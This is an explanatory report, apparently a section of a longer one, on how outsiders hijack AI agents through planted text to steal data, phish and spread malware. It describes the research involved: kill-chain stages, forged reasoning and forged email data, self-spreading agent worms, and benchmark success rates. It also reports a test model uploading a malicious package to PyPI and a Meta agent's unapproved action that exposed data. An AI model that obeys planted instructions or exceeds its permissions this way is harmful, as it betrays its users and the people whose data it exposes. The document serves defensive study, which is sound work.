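# Data theft, phishing and malware spread through AI agents in systems the attacker cannot enter

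## What an AI agent lets an outsider do in systems the outsider cannot enter

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over several steps for a user. A tool is a function the model can call to do something, such as read a file, send an email or run a command. The agent's environment is the system in which those actions take effect, such as a mailbox, a company's file store or a code repository. Access rules normally keep strangers out of the environment. An agent is useful because it gets past those rules on its user's behalf, but this also creates a security problem. Someone who has no access to the environment may still be able to supply text that the agent reads, and the right text may get the agent to move data out, send fraudulent messages in its user's name or spread malicious software.

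Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US government in March that "AI agent" still has no rigorous, settled definition. It was replying to a notice from NIST, the US standards institute. That notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), uses a workable definition, in which an agent consists of at least one generative model and surrounding software that gives it tools to take discretionary actions.

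### An assistant with access to the mailbox

An office worker might connect an AI assistant to a work mailbox and the company's shared files, and ask it each morning to summarize the unread mail. The assistant reads the mail, opens a contract or spreadsheet when a message refers to one, and sends routine replies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, starts from a similar hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot.

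The language model inside this assistant produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with text that names a tool and gives the settings for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

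To carry out a call, the harness authenticates to the mail server with a stored credential, either a password or, preferably, an access token that the mail provider issued when the worker clicked "allow". The server checks the credential but has no way to check whose idea the request was. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment could go through because the vendor and amount may be permitted, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI uses the term "reachable surface" for the data an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. For the mail assistant, that includes the whole mailbox, the shared files and anyone with an email address.

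### One stream of text

The developer's instructions, the worker's request and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give priority to some of them, which helps, but nothing in the model enforces the labels.

Security people often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining "prompt injection" by analogy with it. The attacks are similar, but the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never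 treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model cannot make this separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues make the same distinction in *Agentic AI Security* (2025), where the attacker is the end user in a direct injection and whoever owns or supplies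 the outside information in an indirect one.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. An attacker can leave the text on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, email it, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. The text can be invisible to users, as when hidden instructions on a page open in Microsoft's Edge browser affected the Bing Chat sidebar. The team also demonstrated attacks on code-completion engines and on applications it had built with GPT-4. These demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attack works but not how often. The case closest to the office assistant is a program that reads hostile mail, looks up personal data and sends it off. The 2023 paper describes this only as something that could become possible.

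The attacker needs only the worker's email address. Willison imagines a friendly message telling the assistant that its owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to the sender and then deleted. The model will not always comply, since the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. When it does carry out the attacker's task, the outcome is called hijacking. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an account of the institute's own tests, instead uses "agent hijacking" for the attack itself, so a count based on that definition would include failed attempts.

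### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

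Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the system and its user but could not specify which it was using for a given write. As a remedy, Hardy proposed capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would then have to supply the permission along with the name.

The mail assistant is a deputy in this sense because it has legitimate permissions, and a stranger who lacks them tricks it into using them. But Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through web requests, explains that in the classical case it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what its principal intended. The worker did ask the assistant to read that email. Capabilities could keep the assistant away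 from files the worker never gave it access to, but the worker did give it access to the mailbox. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly.

"Confused deputy" also has a narrower sense. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it means an agent whose own user lacks permission for the request, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everybody's salary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the wider sense, in which injected content misdirects an authorised agent, and distinguishes this from the theft of a credential that the attacker then uses from somewhere else. A stolen token may appear in the logs at an unfamiliar location, whereas a confused deputy uses its usual token from its usual location,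 so the access itself looks legitimate.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent that reads untrusted content can leak data if it also has access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison identified this combination and named it the lethal trifecta. The office assistant has all three abilities through the mailbox alone, since old mail is private, anyone can send new mail, and the assistant can reply. Willison's other example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, a single tool that could read public bug reports filed by an attacker, read private repositories, and publish proposed code changes.

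The outbound channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. It can be any route by which information can leave, including a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. A web address can contain text, and whoever runs the server receives that text when software requests the address. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages therefore does not necessarily close the channel.

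This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities. Meta turned that into a rule for developers: without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session. Meta's properties are broader than Willison's. The second covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and the third covers changing anything as well as communicating. They need to be broader because the trifecta describes theft, and an attacker can do a good deal of harm through an agent without stealing anything. Developers still have to judge what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads strangers' mail and sends messages from a respected address, but sees no private data, passes Meta's rule unless the developer counts the address as a sensitive system, which the developer should do.

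### What each harm needs

According to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), a successful injection can make an agent leak data, run arbitrary commands, alter files, send unauthorised emails and call outside services. What an attacker can get from an agent depends on its permissions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that permissions broader or longer-lived than the task needs worsen the problem.

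Data exfiltration means moving data out of an environment to someone not entitled to it. It requires read access and an outbound channel. Controlling only the channel can leave data exposed. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a human approve every outgoing message limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive record and may have another permitted way to send it out.

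Phishing means sending messages that impersonate a trusted party to make the recipient give up secrets, open a link or run a file. A phisher needs an identity to send from and people to send to. An ordinary phisher has to fake or buy these, but the office assistant already has a real employee's address and a mailbox full of that employee's contacts. The attacker doesn't need private data, though a message that continues last week's conversation will presumably convince more people. Greshake and colleagues also described a version without email, in which the hijacked assistant recommends a scam site to its own user or asks the user for a password. They suspected that people might trust a search engine's answer more than a suspicious email.

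Malware is software that acts against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. To distribute it, an agent needs the right to run or publish code, which the mail assistant lacks. The mail assistant could forward an infected attachment, but a person would still have to open it, which makes the case closer to phishing. A coding agent is better placed to spread malware. In an example from OpenAI, a repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software component and switch off a security test. If the agent can also put its changes into production, they can reach everyone who installs the product. That would be a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches many victims by tampering with software they install from a source they trust.

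Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injected instruction can tell a mail assistant to send copies of that instruction to other people, whose assistants then do the same. The text spreads like a computer worm but needs only permission to read and send mail, not to run code, so it does not fit these definitions neatly.

### Four situations that look alike

A leaked file looks the same whether a hijacked agent leaked it or it leaked some other way. When an agent is hijacked, the user is honest, the model and its tools are genuine, and only the content the agent reads is hostile.

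A malicious add-on is a different problem because the attacker controls part of the agent. Users extend agents with third-party tools, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic notes that a compromised tool is dangerous because it both runs code and returns text straight into the model's context. The danger is greatest with tools on someone else's server, because the operator can change their behaviour after the user has approved them, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect. An add-on can also copy the data that passes through it while the model behaves normally, so finding no injected text does not rule out a malicious add-on. NIST separately lists models with backdoors, which are deliberately planted hidden behaviours.

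Criminals also run AI agents themselves. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes actors who abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. An attacker who runs the agent does not have to trick it, but the agent starts with no permissions in the victim's systems and has to break in or deceive someone into letting it in. These cases are evidence of how much AI helps attackers, but they do not show what a company's own assistant can be made to give away. NIST left this kind of misuse out of its inquiry.

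An agent can also do the same harm without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Chhabra and colleagues add that harm can come from badly worded requests and from long conversations in which the agent drifts from its instructions. In a real incident, reported by Jyoti Mann in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, an agent's unapproved action led to the exposure of company and user data to Meta employees who had no right to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer caused the exposure by following the agent's flawed advice.

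During Anthropic's own safety testing, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No outsider had hijacked the model. The test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the model was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

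### Which evidence answers which question

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among those who answered NIST that agents bring novel security threats, though this is a finding about opinion. Anthropic said in its answer that its list of threats came from research and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), not from observed incidents. It added that most attackers still earned more from ordinary phishing and ransomware.

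Whether an attack is possible is the easiest question to settle. An analyst can answer it from a system's design by tracing permissions and data paths, and can rule an attack out if a necessary permission is missing. A demonstration on a live product shows that the attack worked on that product, with the vendor's defences in place, on the day of the test. Willison listed seventeen affected products and features between April 2023 and June 2025, and reported that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, so an old demonstration is weak evidence about the current version.

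Controlled tests measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the attacker's task. The rate applies only to the attacks and tasks tested, and a more inventive attacker may succeed more often.

Tests and demonstrations don't need a victim, so they can't show whether these attacks have happened in practice. Case reports can show that, and counts from the field, such as scans of the web for planted instructions, can indicate how widespread the attacks are. But a scan can find planted instructions without finding any agent that followed them. Determining how much harm was done, and by which of the four routes, takes an investigation with access to the agent's records. OpenAI separates an attempted action from its completed impact, and only records from the affected systems can show whether an attempt succeeded.

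## What system design alone shows: the steps from planted text to harm

An outsider's text must pass through several steps before it harms anyone, and each step depends on something in the system's design, such as a permission, a memory or a connection to another program. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) arranges these steps in seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that security analysts use to break down a conventional intrusion. "Promptware" is the paper's term for text, images or audio that an attacker designs to act as malware through an application's language model.

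### Seven stages in an invented example

None of the attacks Brodt and colleagues reviewed went through all seven stages, so this example is invented. Suppose the office assistant can also fetch web pages and keep notes in long-term memory.

The attacker gains *initial access* by emailing the worker a message that contains instructions. This stage ends when the assistant opens the message and the text enters the model's context, which is all the input the model has when it chooses its next step. The developer has told the assistant never to send contracts outside the company, so the attacker also needs *privilege escalation*. In ordinary computing, this means gaining an administrator's rights. Here it means jailbreaking, which is getting the model to do something it can already do but that its training or instructions forbid. For example, the message might falsely claim that the worker has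 approved an exception.

*Reconnaissance* comes later than in a conventional intrusion, because the attacker can use the hijacked model to look around from inside. The assistant searches its tools and folders and finds a folder full of supplier contracts. For *persistence*, it saves the attacker's instructions to its memory, and they load into every later conversation. The original email provides weaker persistence while it stays in the mailbox, because it takes effect again whenever a search retrieves it.

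Following the saved note, the assistant checks a certain web page each morning. This gives the attacker *command and control*, because they can change the assistant's orders by editing the page, without sending another email. *Lateral movement* happens when the assistant sends the same instructions to a colleague, whose own assistant reads them. In the final stage, *actions on objective*, the assistant emails the contracts to the attacker.

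Many attacks need only some of these stages. An attacker who already knows the product can skip reconnaissance, and no jailbreak is needed if the assistant would send contracts to anyone who asked. Command and control depends on persistence, so an assistant without a memory is harder to steer over time. But the theft requires only reading and sending, so an assistant with no memory and no web access could still give away the contracts the first time it opened the email. Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as a tool for structured thinking and accept that attackers may skip or merge stages.

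They applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026:

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

Twenty-two attacks covered four or more stages, according to the paper's attack-by-attack list. The abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one" and the introduction gives it as "at least fifteen". Fifteen is the count for the last period alone. Twenty-one may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table has three.

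About half of the attacks achieved persistence, including EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Eleven achieved lateral movement, and only one included reconnaissance. Two achieved command and control through prompts. Some others used the hijacked agent to run ordinary malware, which then provided remote control by conventional means.

The chains have clearly become longer since 2023, as agents have gained memory and tools. But the sample consists of prominent cases, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have an incentive to show the longest chain they can build. The number of stages is also a poor measure of damage, since an attack that took secrets from GitHub Copilot needed only three stages.

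### Reach as a graph

The kill chain gives the order of events but not how far an attacker can get in a particular company. To work that out, an analyst can draw each environment as a point and add an arrow from A to B wherever an agent can read A and write to B. "Write" here covers any action that leaves a trace, including sending a message, running a command or requesting a web address. Text planted in A can then influence what happens in B. The attacker's reach is every environment the analyst can get to by following arrows from one where the attacker can write.

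To steal data, the attacker also needs an agent within reach that can read the private data, and arrows in the graph must lead from that data to a place the attacker can read. If one agent supplies all of this, it has the lethal trifecta, but the graph also shows cases in which several agents each supply a part.

An agent that reads *r* places and writes to *w* places creates *r* × *w* arrows, so reach can grow faster than the number of tools. Without its web tool, the office assistant reads two places (the mailbox and the shared files) and writes to one (outgoing mail), which makes two arrows. The web tool adds one place to read and one to write, making 3 × 2 = 6 arrows. An attacker can now plant text on a web page without knowing the worker's email address, and can get data out through a web request even if a person approves every email. Similarly, if the worker lets the assistant edit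 the shared files and a coding agent takes its specifications from them, a path runs from a stranger's email to the company's code.

Ordinary tools can become dangerous when an agent uses them together. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol and judged that 1,062 (8.7%) could play a part in a theft by bringing in outside content, reading private data or sending data out. The attack they describe joins several of these legitimate tools into one sequence. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case from the security company Snyk in which one server fetched web pages and another converted local files to text. Each tool call looked valid by itself, and the theft was visible only in the whole sequence.

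Li, Fu and colleagues built a graph of this kind in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. They took 13,598 skills that the ClawHub marketplace had rated clean and drew an arrow from one skill to another only if the first's output could serve as the second's input, the agent could see that output, and the agent controlled that input. They then searched for paths from private data or untrusted content to a forbidden action and found 612 insecure combinations. One combines a skill that reads projects on the code-hosting site GitLab with a skill that installs and runs projects. If a user has both, anyone who can post in a public GitLab issue can run code on the user's machine.

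Li and colleagues tested paths that had passed further checks on nine pairings of agent software and language model, and 79.2% of the attacks worked on average. With one model, GLM-5.1, paths taken from the graph alone worked only 18.2% of the time, against 85.6% for the full method, which also tests whether the data gets through and whether a plausible task would connect the skills. An arrow in the graph means only that a channel exists, and most channels are no use to an attacker. Stricter rules for drawing arrows help. *X-AgentRed* (2026) connects two tools only if the effect of one meets a condition the other needs. Creating a document, for instance, gives a sharing tool something to share, but reading a document doesn't give permission to change who can see it.

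Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, scanned the code of 10,121 tool servers and got 8,422 reports of dangerous tool chains, though they warn that this is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. They checked 20 of the reports by hand in an isolated sandbox and reproduced 19. None of the 19 worked with the last tool alone, which is good evidence that the attacks depended on combining tools. But the study assumes an attacker who can already call the tools, so it doesn't establish that planted text would lead an agent to use the same chains.

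### Why models act on planted text

A path is useful to an attacker only if the model acts on what it reads. Developers label each part of the model's input with a role, such as system, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that these labels fail because models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, so a command on a web page works if it sounds like it came from a user.

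To test this, the researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. It gave passages in the style of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The pattern was the same in four models for text that users had written. Under a tool-output label, which a command hidden in a web page would carry, this text still scored 76–88% as user text.

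The researchers also tested whether this confusion leads to successful attacks. They had agents summarise a web page while they had access to a file of secrets. A planted command to upload the file succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models. When the page also contained forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70%. In a separate chat test, rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style cut success from 61% to 10%, which is fairly strong evidence that style is a cause. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a file, success rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

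Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks by recognising them rather than by tracking where text came from, so new phrasings will keep getting through. The low success rate of plain commands shows that recognition still stops many attacks. The classifier work covers only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish roles better.

Even a model that never mistook data for instructions could mistake an attacker's data for data from a trusted source. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, start from the fact that some of the data an agent reads is more trustworthy than the rest. In an email record, for example, the mail service fills in the sender, but an attacker can write the body and make part of it look like a separate email from somebody else. Software that parses the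 record strictly would still treat it as one email, but the model interprets punctuation loosely and may treat it as two, the second apparently from a colleague. If a worker has asked the assistant to pay whatever the finance manager's latest message specifies, the assistant may take the amount and account number from the attacker's text. That text need not contain any instruction, because the assistant is still doing the task the worker gave it.

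Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data and *U* the untrusted data, and suppose the attacker adds text *A* to *U*. Ordinary instruction injection succeeds when the model responds to (*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) roughly as it would to (*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*). Agent data injection succeeds when it responds roughly as it would to (*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*). Defences that only keep *A* out of *I* do not prevent agent data injection.

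Choi and colleagues tried both attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, and forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A filter for hostile input caught none of the forgeries. Strictly tracking where each piece of data came from stopped all of them, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

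In tests, three real coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, also mistook a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's and ran the command in it. The agents asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they displayed was based on the forged comment. The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data, which is easy to find out for open-source tools and harder for formats that exist only on a vendor's servers. The attack often doesn't need the jailbreak step of the kill chain, because the planted text contains nothing that would trigger a refusal.

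### Spread from agent to agent

Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an injected instruction could copy itself from one mail assistant to the next. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated this with the Morris II worm. An assistant stored an email containing the instruction and later retrieved it while writing replies, which then carried the instruction to other assistants. Prompt Infection, in October 2024, demonstrated an instruction spreading between agents that worked together inside one system.

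*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an older result by Kephart and White, who modelled computer viruses as epidemics and showed that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. If each hijacked agent sends the message to its contacts once, the average number of new hijacks it causes is the number of contacts, times the share of messages that suitable agents read, times the share of those agents that the message hijacks. The message keeps spreading if this number is above 1, at least until the attacker runs out of new agents, and dies out if it is below 1.

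In an invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 emails with instructions in them. Agents that can send mail read 10% of these, or 100, and 2% of those 100 agents obey, so the attacker hijacks two. Each hijacked agent writes to 15 contacts, so 30 phishing messages go out from real people's accounts.

Now suppose those messages carry the instructions too. Of the 15 that one agent sends, an average of 1.5 reach another agent that can send mail, and 2% of those agents obey, so each hijack causes 0.03 new ones on average. Over all generations the expected total is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.03), or about 2.06 hijacks, barely more than the 2 expected from the attacker's own 1,000 emails. To reach the threshold of 1 new hijack per hijack at the same percentages, each agent would have to write to 500 people. With 15 contacts, a suitable agent would have to read every message, and about 6.7% of those agents would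 have to obey.

Those conditions are far-fetched for office mail but less so for agents that mostly talk to each other. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for OpenClaw, a program for running an agent on one's own machine and connecting it to messaging services. The worm gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file. The agent then follows them at every restart and passes them to other agents in shared chat channels. The full cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the language model. Assuming that each agent meets five others per cycle, Zhang and colleagues calculated 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent.

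That is at least 67 times the 0.03 in the invented example, even with a third of the contacts. Part of the difference arises because every contact in their calculation is a suitable agent, compared with one in ten in the example. The rest comes from the success rate, which they measured after allowing up to three attempts per target and eight conversational turns per attempt. They ran the trials on an isolated network, and they assumed the figure of five contacts. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the worm completely, but hardly any of the public configurations they examined used effective controls. Copying also degrades the message. Chains lasted 3.0 steps on average where models had to retype the instructions, compared with 4.8 out of a possible five where the worm travelled as an installable skill. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026)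 reports worms spreading between different agent programs through files that the agents save and later reload.

Success rates can also depend heavily on how the message arrives. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies unsafe behaviour that starts by accident rather than with an attacker, but in both cases an agent has to encounter the unsafe plan, adopt it, and then fail to correct itself. On normal tasks, the agents tested did harm in 0–5% of runs. When the researchers gave them a record of an unsafe task already under way, they did harm in 40–95% of runs, more than when they were simply asked for the same harmful act. Because the researchers inserted the record themselves, this measures only adoption. They say they have not measured how often this happens naturally or demonstrated a cascade that runs by itself.

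### Rates, attackers and losses

The 2% in the email example is a guess, and the later figures scale with it. At 20%, the same 1,000 emails would produce 20 hijacks and 300 phishing messages, and each hijack would cause 0.3 new hijacks. That is still below the threshold, but people would receive ten times as many phishing messages. An analyst can't tell from the permissions which percentage is closer to the truth, or what share of the mail is read by suitable agents.

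Some stages have hardly any test results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, which is how poisoned memory causes harm. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gap is large enough that some errors would not change this finding.

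Attackers also choose among paths, but the graph treats all paths alike. One attacker may send 1,000 identical emails, and another may spend a month on a single message to one company, which would make the 2% meaningless. Many may leave agents alone for as long as ordinary phishing pays better. A fast worm may be a poor choice for a thief because it is more likely to be noticed.

The graph can show that an assistant is able to send the contracts to a stranger, but the company's loss depends on what the contracts contain and what the stranger does next. Likewise, thirty phishing messages could cause no loss if the recipients delete them, or a large loss if one recipient approves payments.

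## Controlled tests: how often hijacked agents steal data, phish or run malware

The 2% in the email example was a guess. To measure how often agents follow planted instructions, researchers build a simulated workplace, plant an instruction where a stranger could have put it, and give the agent an ordinary task. They then count how often the agent also carries out the planted instruction.

### Two tasks in every test

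Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four imitation workplaces and filled them with invented data. Each test case combines a task from the user with a task from the attacker. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment, which gave 629 cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Pairs | Example of an attacker's task |
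|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

In a Workspace case, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, and text the agent reads while answering contains an instruction to email a security code to the attacker. When the agent finishes, a short program compares the environment before and after. The attack succeeded if the security code went to the attacker's address. A second check tests whether the user got the right answer. Both checks are ordinary programs because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge.

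An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out every part of it. One Travel task told the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o, the model the team studied most closely, never did both but often did one, so a real user could have lost money or personal data in an attack scored as a failure. In the Slack environment, by contrast, attacks succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned there.

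Attackers gained little from knowing the names of the user and the model. A generic message that named neither succeeded in 45.8% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a message that named both correctly. A wrong name cut the success rate to about 23%.

More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because a weak model can obey the planted text and then fail at the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the agent gets the attacker's task as if its own user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is little evidence of security. AgentDojo now has over 900 pairs.

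### Attacks written for one model

In January 2025, NIST published tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the hardest models to hijack. The model is long out of date, but the tests show how much results depend on the attacks used.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that ran the tests, added tasks to AgentDojo that were closer to real crime. In one, the agent had to download a program from an untrusted address and run it on an isolated system that stood in for the user's computer. In another, it had to steal data in bulk, for example by sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. In the phishing task, it had to email everyone the user had a meeting with, personalising each message and including a link that supposedly led to meeting notes. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow the malicious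 instructions in all three areas. The tests didn't go beyond the agent's action, so the phishing result doesn't show how many people would have opened the link.

CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time in the Workspace environment, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The testers developed the new attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others, so the increase didn't come from tailoring them to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker could succeed without detailed knowledge of the victim's system.

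Only the attack changed between the two measurements. The agent usually resisted attacks that people already knew about, so the 11% alone would have wrongly suggested that it usually resists hijacking.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker who fails once may succeed on a later try. CAISI tested five attacker tasks with an average success rate of 57%. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average share of attacks that worked at least once rose to 80%.

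That is less than simple probability would predict. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.57 and *n* = 25, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, so the formula predicts nearly 100%. It predicts 82% after only two attempts.

The formula goes wrong because 57% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. An attack that nearly always works gains almost nothing from more attempts, and one that never works gains nothing at all. The correct procedure is to apply the formula to each task separately and average the results afterwards. These invented rates reproduce both of CAISI's averages:

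| Task | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | about 100% |
| B | 85% | about 100% |
| C | 75% | about 100% |
| D | 30% | 99.99% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Many other sets of rates would also fit the 80%, and success varies within a task too, depending on what the user asked for. But most of the remaining 20% must come from cases in which the attack almost never works, because an attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt has only a 7% chance of failing 25 times in a row, while one with a 1% chance of success has a 78% chance of doing so.

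This matters for the office assistant because it reads new mail every morning, and an email costs almost nothing to send. A one-attempt rate understates the risk from a patient attacker, but putting an average rate into the formula overstates it. It is more useful to know which tasks are practically immune and which only take more attempts. Outside a laboratory, repetition also makes the attacker easier to notice, since 25 strange emails are more likely to attract attention than one.

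### What an average hides

CAISI's five tasks ranged from a nuisance to a serious crime:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending out a two-factor authentication code
- phishing everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

If the invented 95% in the table is for the harmless email and the 0% is for the malicious script, swapping them leaves the average at 57% but means the attacker can almost always run software on the user's machine.

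The malicious script had a high success rate in the test. This is the most worrying result, because an attacker who can run one script can go on to many other attacks. The file theft rarely succeeded, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, because a single success could be far worse for the victim than many harmless emails. The theft was also the longest of the five tasks, and an agent that sends out the files but never writes the ransom note has already done much of the damage.

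### Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025, CAISI used hijacking tests again to compare models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login credentials.

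A twelvefold ratio could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, so it doesn't show how often any of this happened. The announcement gives no rates for individual tasks, but the trade press does. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading US model produced none. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, writes that R1 tried to send out two-factor codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Both figures are consistent with a large gap, but they come from press accounts and deserve less weight than the twelvefold average. Ticong is not always exact, and puts the growth in DeepSeek downloads at "more than 1,000%" where NIST has "nearly 1,000%".

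In NIST's announcement, the US Commerce Secretary also declares that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This political message doesn't justify rejecting NIST's measurements, but it is a reason to look for others.

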